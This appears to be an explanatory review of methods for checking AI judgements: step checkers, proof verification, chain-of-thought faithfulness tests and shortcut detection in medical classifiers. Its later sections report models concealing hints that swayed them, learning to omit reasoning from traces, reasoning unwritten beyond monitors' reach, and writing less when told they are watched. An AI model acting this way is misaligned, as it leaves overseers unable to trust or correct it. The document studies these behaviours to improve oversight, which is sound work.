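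The example assumes that a position doesn't include earlier choices. For a language model, the position is normally all the text so far, so the final step identifies the whole sequence and $C$ is also 1,024. Process supervision relies on the same kind of coverage, so under the theorem the two kinds of supervision can still be roughly equal, even though it guarantees little for either.

The assumption that rewards add up to the outcome matters more for wrong-route verdicts. In the solution to 15% of 80, both lines are wrong and would earn nothing if the rewards measured validity, but the solution gets full marks because its final answer matches the key. Rewards fitted to such totals would credit the false lines. The theorem is therefore about how efficiently a model can learn to reach right answers. It doesn't imply that answer labels are enough to teach which steps are valid, or that an evaluator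 can tell from the outcome whether a particular solution was sound.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a suitable step reward is the *change* a step makes to a policy's expected success. Rewarding the expected success itself, which is what sampled continuations estimate, can lead to worse results. For example, a pointless step in a nearly finished solution would earn a high reward because the solution is likely to succeed anyway.

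### How well checkers find the first error

Researchers usually compare step checkers by their F1 score on ProcessBench. The checker reads a solution and either names the first faulty step or declares the solution sound. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A checker with $a$ at 60% and $b$ at 90% scores 72. A checker that passes every solution scores 0, even though it is right about every sound one.

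The table gives average scores over the four problem sets. Most come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). TIPS is that paper's own method.

| Checker | Source of its training labels for step checking | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
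| Claude Opus 4.7 | None, only a prompt | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, only a prompt | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Final answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, only a prompt | 87.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly twice as high with human labels as with sampled continuations. Scores fall as problems get harder. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 85.3 on grade-school problems and 73.4 on Omni-MATH.

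An evaluator can't put an F1 score directly into a cost calculation. The false alarm rate is $1-b$, but $a$ is stricter than the detection rate, since a checker that flags the wrong line of a faulty solution gets no credit. The score also doesn't isolate wrong-route verdicts, because only 521 of ProcessBench's 2,221 faulty solutions reached the right answer. In the other 1,700, a checker that can solve the problem can infer from the wrong answer that there is a mistake to find, a clue it lacks when the answer is right.

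Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by kind. The researchers used GPT-4o to plant particular kinds of error in correct solutions. The best model they tested scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. The strongest dedicated process reward model scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence, where people scored 86.1, but only 60.3 on missing conditions and assumptions, where people scored 81.6.

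### Learning to check steps from final answers

The TIPS model in the table was trained without step labels. Fan and colleagues have the model read a solution, write an analysis, label every step, and then judge whether the solution succeeds. The model earns a reward of 1 if that final judgement is right and 0 if not, whatever step labels it gave. An analysis that finds the real mistake is more likely to lead to the right judgement, so training reinforces it. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the model's F1 from 60.3 to 85.2. In a test on a related model, training added 13.9 points when the model wrote the analysis and only 0.7 when it didn't.

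Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the analysis must reveal about the steps. Let $Z$ be the analysis, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the solution succeeds, $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything, and $P_e$ its error rate in judging success. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the analysis carries about the steps. The right side has three terms: the initial uncertainty about the outcome, a deduction for the model's mistakes, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew which steps were correct. Fan and colleagues expect this last term to be small in mathematics.

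ProcessBench allows a rough check of that expectation. Half its solutions have right answers, so there is initially one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing whether a solution contains an error reduces this to about 0.1 bits on grade-school problems, but only to about 0.7 on Omni-MATH, because so many faulty solutions there reach the right answer. Knowing the position of the error might reduce the uncertainty further, but the bound is clearly weaker where faulty reasoning often leads to correct verdicts. The model still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so training can work better than the bound guarantees.

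This training can also fail. When Fan and colleagues used it on the older Qwen2.5-7B, the model quickly got better at judging outcomes, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. They think it had found a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the error, which would make its own correct judgements wrong-route verdicts. Gains were also smaller for agents that use software tools. The model that reached 85.2 in mathematics improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first error. An agent may fail because it omitted something, in which case there may be no faulty step to mark.

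### Checking whole proofs with small models

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to accept or reject Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

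The models differed more in consistency. Each model judged every proof three times, and the small models were up to 25 percentage points less likely than the large ones to give the same verdict each time. The small models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average, but the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated a proof's bad argument and endorsed it. At other times, it filled a gap with its own argument and passed the proof as if the author had supplied it.

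Instructions also had a large effect. Prompting GPT-5.2 to mark strictly step by step lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because it rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker going one step at a time can miss the overall structure that resolves an apparent gap.

The team searched for better prompts to find out whether small models lacked the ability to find errors or only the right instructions, and ended up with twelve. One made use of the models' habit of filling gaps by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair needed real changes. GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the twelve prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. When the researchers tried the same prompts on two other small models, about 85% of the errors those models reported matched the ones on record. Some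 of the rest may have been genuine second errors, but in other cases the model probably rejected a flawed proof for a bad reason.

Prompts tuned to find errors also reject sound proofs, in one case 37.3% of them. Naik and colleagues built a panel that calls the same model twelve times, using eight different prompts. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the large models, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. An evaluator therefore doesn't need the largest models for proofs of this kind, but must make twelve calls per proof.

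### Theoria: a licence for every change

Missing assumptions are hard to find because nothing on the page is wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to make them visible by rewriting a solution as a series of states. A state is a list of what the argument has established so far, with a slot for the answer. Each step changes the list and must name one of three justifications:

- a citation of a theorem, definition or rule
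- a computation
- a fact given directly in the problem

If $\Delta(S_{i-1},S_i)$ is the set of changes between two states and $L(e_i)$ is the set of changes that the stated evidence permits, then a step is acceptable only if

$$\Delta(S_{i-1},S_i) \subseteq L(e_i).$$

Any premise that the step needs must already be on the list. It isn't enough for the new state to be true.

Suppose the problem is to find the positive number $x$ with $x^2 = 5x$, and a solution divides both sides by $x$ to get 5. The first state contains the equation and an empty answer slot, and the second contains the answer 5, with "computation" as the justification. A judge should reject this step because dividing by $x$ requires that $x$ isn't zero, and the first state doesn't include that fact. The repaired version first adds that $x$ is positive, as a fact from the problem, then adds that positive numbers aren't zero,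 and then divides. If $x$ weren't required to be positive, the repair would fail, as it should, because 0 would also be a solution.

In Theoria, one model solves the problem with the help of web search, and another rewrites the solution as states. Separate AI judges check each step according to its type of justification, and one judge checks the first state against the problem. A filter overrides a rejection if every objection is pedantic, and the system can add a standard convention as an explicit assumption if the convention has a published source. After a limited number of repairs, Theoria either certifies the answer or declines it. A person can inspect and dispute each step, but the result isn't a certificate in the strict sense because language models do the checking.

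Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval, 84.5% to 95.4%). They compared it with a much simpler method, in which a model reads the solution and gives a single confidence score.

| Method | Answers accepted | Right answers | Precision |
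|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 185 | 155 | 83.8% |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus, 105 highest scores | 105 | 97 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 105 highest scores | 105 | 98 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 134 | 90.5% |

At equal coverage, the single score was at least as precise as Theoria, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. When Claude Opus could choose which answers to accept, it passed 38 more right answers than Theoria and only 5 more wrong ones. Someone who wants only correct answers therefore has no reason to use Theoria's many steps. Theoria also declined 58 of the 155 answers that the solver had got right. Some of those may have had faulty reasoning, in which case declining them was correct, but that can't be checked against the answer key.

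Saldivar and Slivinski argue that the two approaches complement each other because they make different mistakes. Of the 11 problems that either Theoria or GPT-5.5 got wrong, only 4 were ones they both got wrong. But the overlap between Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 was the same, so any second judge might help as much as Theoria's format. A majority vote of all three accepted 109 answers with a precision of 93.6%.

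Theoria was better than a single overall judgement at finding errors in the reasoning itself. In a test with 95 machine-written proofs, each containing one planted error, Theoria's judges caught 94.7% of the errors and the overall judgement caught 83.2%. Both methods used GPT-5.5, so the format and the division of labour account for the difference. Most of the difference was in hidden premises, of which Theoria caught 29 out of 32 and the overall judgement caught 20. Theoria also caught all 20 invented citations, while the overall judgement caught 18. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and invented citations but not with arithmetic or misapplied theorems.

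Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody wrote these proofs to deceive Theoria's judges. In a smaller test with six sound proofs, neither method raised a false alarm in the end, but six proofs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A misreading of the problem can also pass every check. If the first state has "at least" where the problem has "at most", and its judge misses the error, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step has a proper licence.

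The format suits some subjects better than others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where a plan for making a compound is hard to break into licensed steps. An essay grader's judgement that an argument is persuasive would be even harder to break down, because it is not a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question.

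## Testing whether stated reasons produced the verdict

A marker can approve every line of a solution without knowing whether the model used any of it to reach its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a language model what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose 7.2% from five options. Another model might recognise the right option at once and then write the same working because its training had rewarded showing it.

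The two outputs would be identical, so even an expert reader couldn't tell which model had used what it wrote. The models differ only in what they would have answered if the working had been different. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the answer depends on the trace when

$$p(a \mid q, r) \neq p(a \mid q, r')$$

for an altered trace $r'$. A reader sees one trace and one answer, which is never enough to compare the two sides. An investigator has to change something and run the model again, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.

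### Planting a hint

An investigator can test whether the stated reasons produced the verdict by changing the question. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would include the professor's opinion as a reason.

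According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. The models they tested followed suggestions from supposed experts but rarely mentioned those suggestions in their traces. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model reported what influenced its answer.

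If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its explanation has almost certainly left out a cause of the verdict. A small doubt remains because adding any text to a prompt can change the answer. A control run with an irrelevant remark in place of the hint would show how often that happens.

An explanation that mentions the hint, which is a conspicuous cue, may still omit unplanted cues that affected the verdict, such as the length of an essay.

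Most of these studies use hints that point to wrong answers, which makes the hint's influence easy to see but leaves out correct verdicts. To test correct verdicts, researchers should instead take questions that the model gets wrong and add a hint that points to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave this way, tests with wrong hints greatly overstate how often a model would disclose that a hint helped it reach a correct answer.

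How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the hint's form. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned a hint far more often when it was an equation than when it was a bare answer, whether or not the hint was right. A likely reason is that a model can copy a bare answer but has to work out an equation, which then appears in its written reasoning.

### Three counts of the same traces

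The result can also depend on how someone decides whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 questions from two academic tests, with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The five types of hint attributed an answer to a professor (sycophancy hints), told the model that it had given that answer before (consistency hints), or drew on the question's metadata, the grading system, or information that the model should not have used.

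The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then classified all of these traces in three ways.

| Classifier | Counts a trace as faithful if | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | It matches one of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Keyword search plus three AI judges | It matches a pattern, or most of the judges find an acknowledgement | 82.6% |
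| Claude Sonnet 4 | This AI judge finds that the model treated the hint as a reason for its answer | 69.7% |

Adding judges to the keyword search could only raise the rate, because every keyword match still counted. The 74.4% figure is the least certain of the three. Young's results by model average about that, but the results by hint type average 82%.

The choice of classifier also changes the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models under the combined classifier, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the combined classifier to third under Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, but scores 94.8% under the combined classifier and 74.8% under Sonnet, though the studies also used different prompts and versions of the model. A buyer who chose the "most faithful" model from a published table could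 therefore be choosing the one that best matched a classifier's keyword list.

### Kappa

The classifiers disagreed most about sycophancy hints, as the counts for the 2,034 cases show.

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Combined classifier: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Combined classifier: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

They agreed on 1,149 traces, or 56.5%. That sounds better than it is, because two classifiers that often say "faithful" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, then

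$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The combined classifier labeled 97% of the traces faithful, and Sonnet labeled 54% faithful. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed on "faithful" for about 52.4% of the traces and on "unfaithful" for about 1.3%, so the expected agreement, $p_e$, is 0.537. The observed agreement was 0.565, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

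Kappa is this low because the two classifiers applied different thresholds for faithfulness, though they agreed on which traces were better. The combined classifier labeled 97% of traces faithful and Sonnet labeled 54%, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 however well they agreed on individual traces. The combined classifier also passed nearly every trace that Sonnet passed.

For hints about the grading system, by contrast, the two rates are close, at 80.6% and 77.7%, and kappa is 0.42, the highest for any type of hint. The classifiers still disagreed on 19% of the traces, but there were many disagreements in each direction, so they mostly cancelled out in the totals. An evaluator who needs to know which verdicts have unfaithful reasons therefore can't rely on two classifiers just because their overall rates are similar.

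### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young traces the disagreement to two ideas of what a model has to acknowledge. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and adds that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The keyword search passes the trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because the model presents the hint as incidental and the analysis as its reason.

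Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's is the better measure of faithfulness. The model gave a different answer before the professor appeared in the prompt, so the chemistry can't fully explain why it chose B. Mentions are still useful to an auditor who only wants to find every prompt that contained a forbidden cue.

Sonnet was more lenient than the combined classifier on metadata hints, though. It passed 69.9% of those traces, compared with 60.4%, partly because it accepted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the hint. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right, and recommends reporting the range of results from at least two classifiers. That needn't cost much, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 traces for $48.99.

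Results for weak hints need extra care because some of the switches might have happened without the hint. Consistency hints led to a switch in only 650 of nearly 6,000 runs, or 11%. If an irrelevant remark would have moved 3% of the runs to the same option, more than a quarter of those 650 traces had no influence to acknowledge. This may partly explain why consistency hints had the lowest rate under Sonnet, 35.5%.

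The result also depends on which text the investigator searches. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledged the hint in 87.8% of traces but in only 32.8% of the answers that followed. Just 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement only in the answer. So in more than half of all cases, an investigator who searched only the answer would have missed an acknowledgement in the trace.

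### Cutting the trace short or corrupting it

An investigator can also damage the trace while leaving the question unchanged. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. To truncate a trace, the researchers cut it off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, making the model answer immediately each time. To corrupt one, they had another model rewrite a sentence to contain a mistake, deleted everything after it, and let the original model continue from there.

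Each test's score is the area over a curve, roughly the average share of damaged traces that led to a different answer. A score of 0 means the damage never changed the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
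| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The same model's answers depended on its traces for algebra but mostly did not for school science, so faithfulness on one task is weak evidence of faithfulness on another. The faithfulness scores also differ from the gain in accuracy. Writing a trace changed many of the model's answers on both logic and text completion, but it hardly improved accuracy on logic and reduced it on text completion.

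In the television question, the researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, got 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the trace. However, the option nearest to 6% was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change and counted the trace as ignored. Open-ended questions avoid this problem.

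If the answer stays the same after an experimenter corrupts a step in the model's reasoning, the investigator should read what the model wrote next. Suppose a model is asked for 15% of 80 and gives the right answer, 12, after faulty working that includes the figure 0.2. The experimenter then changes the 0.2 to 0.5.

- If the model writes 80 × 0.5 = 40 and answers 40, the answer depends on the working.
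- If it writes that 15% is 0.15, recalculates and answers 12, it has corrected the mistake openly, and the new working may well explain the answer.
- If it writes 80 × 0.5 = 40 and still answers 12, the answer came from somewhere else, such as memory.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Young, 2026) describes a version of the test that suits the study of correct verdicts reached by the wrong route, because it uses only traces that ended in a correct answer. The test corrupts a step and deletes everything after it, so the model can't repair the mistake in writing. It does this at up to five positions to find where the trace has the most influence, and compares the model's internal states as well as its answers. The paper presents the result as evidence that faithfulness declines over long chains of reasoning.

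An answer that never changes shows that the model didn't need the trace, but the trace may still be true. For example, someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 can still correctly explain how they know it.

If corrupting the trace changes the answer, the trace had some influence, but it may still leave out what started the reasoning. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a slanted derivation of B and then read its answer off that derivation. Corrupting the derivation would change the answer, so the trace would pass this test even though it never mentions the professor. A hint test would catch the omission. Because the two tests detect different failures, an evaluator who has the resources for both should run both.

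The trace might also influence the answer in ways that readers can't see. Lanham and colleagues replaced it with rows of dots to test whether the model was merely using the extra computing time, and accuracy didn't improve. They also had another model paraphrase the trace without seeing the question, to test whether its wording carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed. Both results favour the ordinary explanation that the model used the trace's content, at least for a model from 2023. The researchers caution that they couldn't independently observe the model's real reasoning and may have overlooked other explanations.

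Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on the reasoning they wrote. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. When the task was to add 2 to 16 numbers, reliance on the trace fell as models grew and as problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

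### Changing the fact that the reasons call decisive

Stated reasons also imply what the model would do in other cases. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as a form of consistency, in which a model's reports about its behaviour should match what it does on related inputs. They point out that each response can look sensible alone, and that the inconsistency appears only when someone compares them.

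Their general test takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the corresponding outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $R$ be true if the inputs are related in some chosen way, and $S$ be true if the outputs are related as they then should be. The score is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R(x_1,x_2) \to S(y_1,y_2)] - 1,$$

which is 0 if the model is consistent and −1 if it isn't. For a lender that must ignore age, $R$ could mean that two applications differ only in age, and $S$ that the decisions are the same.

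Suppose a language model refuses a loan to a sixty-four-year-old and writes that the applicant's debt payments take 45% of income, above a limit of 40%. The model could have given this decision and this reason whether it refuses only people over the debt limit, only people over sixty, or people in either group.

| Change to the application | Debt limit only | Age only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
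| None | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Debt payments cut to 30% of income | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| Age changed to forty | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Both changed | Approves | Approves | Approves |

The investigator has to change the debt alone, then the age alone. Changing both at once would not distinguish the three lenders, because all of them would approve a forty-year-old with less debt. Each altered application also has to be internally consistent. If the age is changed to forty but the application still lists 1980 as the year the applicant left school, the model may infer the real age or react to the contradiction.

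If the decision changes when the debt changes but stays the same when the age changes, the stated reason has passed a demanding test. But the test covers only this application and the two facts the investigator varied, so the lender might still use the applicant's postcode.

If a lender cites an applicant's debt but still refuses the loan when the debt is removed, the result is harder to interpret. The lender may have decided by age alone, so that the stated reason was false, or it may refuse on either ground, so that the reason was true but omitted another that was enough by itself. Changing only the age distinguishes the two, because the first lender would then approve the loan and the second would still refuse it. Changing both facts together doesn't, because both lenders would approve. Both gave the applicant misleading advice, since paying off the debt would not have secured the loan.

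Consistency alone is not enough. A lender that refuses everybody never treats two applicants differently because of age, so Pres and colleagues would train models for both consistency and accuracy. They also note that training can create consistency either by correcting the model's description of its behaviour or by changing the behaviour to fit the description.

### Using traces that are not full explanations

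An overseer may not need a complete account of how a model reached its verdict. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, distinguish a trace that accurately reflects the model's computation from one that only tends to reveal misbehaviour. If the lender's model writes that an applicant is too old to be a good risk, an auditor can act on that sentence without knowing how the rest of the trace affected the verdict.

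Experiments support this more modest use. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read traces caught more than those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer traces usually helped. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in such monitoring alongside other methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

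The argument justifies acting on problems found in a trace, but it doesn't show that a trace with no visible problems can be trusted. Even by Young's most generous count, models failed to acknowledge about one in six of the hints they had followed. So an auditor who finds no mention of age in a thousand traces can't conclude that age didn't affect the verdicts.

Reading a model's reasoning trace also works best when the model has to write to finish the task. A model that needs several steps to get from an applicant's school-leaving year to a refusal, and can't do them all internally, will probably leave some sign of them in the trace, though a model that can do them internally may leave none.

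### Reasoning that models do not write down

That amount has grown quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system, and reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

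The institute measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate of the time horizon from a wider set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The uncertainty is large because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028.

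OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when their *perplexity* is lower, meaning that they predict text better. Some architecture changes also improve this unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Since developers work to lower perplexity anyway, unwritten reasoning is likely to keep improving even if nobody aims for it.

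Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control, and penalising what a trace contains can teach a model to leave things out. When the institute's researchers told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, according to 凤凰网科技, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the results don't show how often they omit things unprompted.

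Some models take account of being watched. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that an evaluator was reading it, and OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. This weakens hint tests in particular, because a model that recognises a planted hint as a test may mention it for that reason, yet not mention a similar cue in ordinary use.

The institute still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Few classification or grading verdicts meet either condition. A person can label an email in seconds and mark a short answer in a minute or two, well below the 40 minutes that GPT-6 Astra managed in mathematics. Mathematical ability may not transfer exactly to these tasks, but the difference in time is large.

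An evaluator can check whether a model needs its reasoning trace by running the same cases with reasoning mode switched off. GPT-5.2 spotted falsified definitions equally often with the mode on and off, so it evidently didn't need a trace for most of those verdicts. If a model gets a case right only with reasoning on, some of the reasoning probably happens in the trace, and the evaluator can truncate or corrupt the trace to find out which part. For cases the model gets right either way, the evaluator will learn more by changing the facts of the case than by studying the trace.

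## Checking classifiers that give no reasons

Many classifiers of images, recordings and financial risk return only a label or a score, so an evaluator has no reasoning to mark or corrupt. But the evaluator can still change the case and see what happens to the verdict, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the grounds that the verdict may rest on, and the cues that might stand in for them.
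2. Hide the permitted evidence and see whether accuracy survives.
3. Remove the suspected cue, or insert it where it doesn't belong, and see whether the verdict changes.
4. Compare accuracy on cases where the cue and the correct label agree with accuracy on cases where they conflict.
5. Test the classifier on data from another source.

Whoever makes the list needs to know where the data came from. Suppose a classifier looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It is allowed to use the edge of the lung and the air around it. It shouldn't use a marker in the corner that identifies the hospital, or a chest drain, which is the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

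A simple way to find which cues a classifier might exploit is to predict the label from those cues alone. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this for five chest conditions, using only the patient's year of birth, sex and position relative to the X-ray beam. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The three cues gave 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart, so an image classifier that could infer them would do well at detecting enlarged hearts without examining the heart.

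### Hiding the permitted evidence

Sourget and colleagues then trained image classifiers on X-rays from the PadChest collection with different parts blacked out. When a box covered the lungs, a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 cases of disease.

One of those two was an enlarged heart, which remains visible between the lungs if only the lungs are hidden. The test therefore works only if the evaluator hides all the permitted evidence. The shape of the mask matters too, because a mask that follows the lungs exactly still shows their outline.

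These classifiers were trained and tested with the lungs hidden, so their success shows that the rest of the image contains usable cues, not that an ordinary classifier relies on them. To test that, the researchers covered parts of the test images given to classifiers trained on whole images. For all five conditions, these classifiers did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A low score here is ambiguous, since the classifier was not trained on half-black images and may do badly on them for that reason alone. A high score with the lungs hidden is clearer evidence that the classifier uses other cues.

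A similar test for speech classifiers uses only the silent parts of recordings. The Pitt corpus, a collection of interviews in which people describe a picture, is widely used in research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier on the recordings, which was 97.2% accurate, and another on only their silent parts, which was 98.9% accurate. They had joined the silences together and removed information about their length, because patients might pause for longer than healthy people, which would be a legitimate clue. In a Mandarin collection, the accuracy from silence was only 57.3%.

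They also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified which interviewers were talking to someone with Alzheimer's 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin collection. This is probably because background noise differed between the patients' recordings and the others.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other collections of clinical speech. The table gives their results with one of three sets of acoustic features. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms for each label. Every speaker in UCLASS stutters, so for that collection the classifier had to identify where each recording took place.

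| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a disorder of speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

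The UCLASS result is the clearest because it shows directly that silence can identify a recording site. The depression result is weaker than it looks, because a score of 0.74 on every input may mean only that the classifier learned little from any of them. About 76% of the participants in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. TORGO has 15 speakers and MDVR-KCL has 37, and the researchers tested on about a fifth of each. MDVR-KCL seems to be an exception, since classification was much worse on silence than on speech, but the score on silence was 0.87 with different features and noise reduction. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them.

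Researchers can also create a cue while preparing the data. Before analysing brain scans, they often use software to remove the skull from the image. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained the same network on scans with and without this step. Its accuracy was 71.1% on whole scans and 81.6% on stripped ones. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% when they reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. They conclude that the network relied mainly on the brain's shape, including contours that the stripping had introduced.

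But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline is partly legitimate evidence. Unstripped scans in black and white also reached 78% at the highest brightness threshold. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't need the contrast, but weaker evidence that it used an artefact instead.

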